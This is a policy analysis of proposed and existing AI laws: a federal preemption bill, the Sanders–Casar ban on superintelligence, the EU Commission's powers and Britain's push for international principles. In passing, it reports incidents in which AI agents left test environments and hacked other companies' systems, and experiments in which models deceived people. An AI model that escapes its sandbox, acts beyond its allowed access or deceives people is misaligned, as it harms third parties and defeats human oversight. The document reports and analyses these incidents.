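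The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Much of the federal bill resembles California's SB 53 with audits and an emergency power added, so California would lose little at first. States would lose more later, because they could no longer try out a stricter rule in this area before Congress adopted it.

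### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning a court would force it to dissolve. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

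According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover more than superintelligence. It would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

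Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it was running by the following March, but it took most of its staff from existing agencies. A Department of AI would have to recruit scarce specialists and then write rules from scratch, so a pause of a year or more seems likely. That is longer than the head start that the AI Futures Project gives the leading country. The length would also depend heavily on the president, since an administration that liked the pause could leave posts empty, while one that disliked it could fill them quickly and write lax rules.

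Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. Sanders compares the task to nuclear arms control between Reagan and Gorbachev. But they were limiting weapons that both countries already had, and neither country stopped before negotiating.

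Sanders's office justifies the bill partly by citing the incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other companies' systems. These incidents are good evidence for tighter control of testing but give weaker support to a permanent ban, because the systems involved fell well short of superintelligence and people managed to stop them. The case for the ban has to rest on a forecast about later systems, a forecast that some people who build AI share. A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, endorsed the bill because he thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

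The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and supports the Stop Rogue AI Act, did not endorse the ban. The group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

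### Testing the definition of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in September. The version in the summary they published on September 3 would have banned AGI as well, because a system only had to equal people across "a broad range" of tasks. The version in their September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity.

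A model might beat experts in mathematics but often fail at simple visual tasks, such as counting the chairs in a photograph. If it was also good at law, medicine and programming, it would probably be illegal under the first definition, since a broad range need not include vision. Under the second, its legality would depend on how "most" is interpreted.

Suppose a court lists ten domains, and the model exceeds people in six of them but not in vision. Six is most of ten, so the model is a superintelligence. Now suppose the developer's lawyer argues that vision is really four domains (counting objects, reading diagrams, judging distances and recognizing faces) and that the model is worse than people at all of them. If the court agrees, the same model exceeds people in only six of 13 domains, so it is legal.

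The court would also have to decide which humans to compare the system with, since a model may know more medicine than almost any adult but less than the best specialist in each branch. It would also have to decide what counts as the system. GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of puzzles depended heavily on the software around the model, so a developer might be able to make a system legal by removing a program that any user could put back. The summary of September 3 covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The release of September 23 does not mention modification.

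Such vagueness is especially serious in a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. Even a developer trying to obey the ban would have trouble doing so, because companies often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then they would already have developed the illegal system.

The test of disempowerment avoids counting domains and comes closer to the danger that people fear. A model that cannot count chairs might still break into a power grid. But nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government to confirm that it could, so officials would have to infer the ability from simulations and narrower tests, and they would disagree about the inference.

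The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is more practical, because testers can look for each one without deciding what superintelligence is. Casar told reporters that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. But existing models already show some of these characteristics. Models have deceived people in experiments, and AI agents write much of the code for their successors. Casar said the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the new department would watch for. On Casar's reading, the bill might ban some models that companies already sell, unless the department set a minimum degree of deception or self-modification.

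The 2017 bill's definition of AGI would make it clearer whether the mathematical model counts as AGI, but it would be no more useful, because a dangerous machine with a serious cognitive, emotional or social weakness could fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act avoids having to decide what counts as AGI by relying on amounts of computing and money, which a company can calculate before it starts training.

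### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has some of the powers that Congress is debating. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission gained the power on August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day for each violation would reach a similar sum in about four years.

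On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may show how far the Commission's powers extend. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's October report on the Commission's inquiries. If they are right, the AI Act has much the same gap as the Kill Switch Act.

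Britain has chosen to seek international agreement on AI before introducing its own bill. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants the international principles to come first.

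An international agreement would reduce the fear that careful countries will fall behind. But Britain could act alone to require companies to report incidents or give its AI Security Institute access to their models, and neither measure would put it at much of a disadvantage. Some British legislators want to go much further. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports on an attempt to ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. One speaker in favor of the ban called such a system "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

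### What each measure assumes

A law can do good only if certain things are true about AI, and some of these measures assume much more than others. The table lists the main assumption behind each.

| Measure | Latest known position | What must be true for it to do good |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The largest models may soon help cause a catastrophe, and tests can detect this |
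| SB 53 | In force | The state and the public lack information that developers have |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September 2026 | Organizations cannot see or control the agents on their own networks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | A model in use may escape control while its developer can still switch it off |
| FRONTIER Act: audits | In committee in September 2026 | The state lacks information, and outside assessors can supply it |
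| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | In committee in September 2026 | A present or coming model may cause a catastrophe, and officials can tell in time |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | Introduced in September 2026 | Advanced models are dangerous now or soon, and the delay makes them safer without handing the lead to a more reckless country |
| Superintelligence bill: ban | Introduced in September 2026 | People could build superintelligence, could not control it, and can recognize it beforehand |
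| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since August 2026 | The Commission lacks information, or some models are too dangerous to sell |
| Britain's international principles | Proposed in November 2026 | Other governments will agree, and the danger will not arrive first |

Only the ban specifically targets machines beyond AGI, and even the case for the ban does not depend on AGI being near. If superintelligence is 50 years away, a ban would do little harm today, provided that its definition does not also cover useful systems that fall short of superintelligence. The pause would stop work immediately whether or not superintelligence was close. A legislator who doubts that AGI is coming therefore has more reason to oppose the pause than the ban. One who thinks AGI is imminent has to ask whether officials could recognize a forbidden system before someone finished building it.
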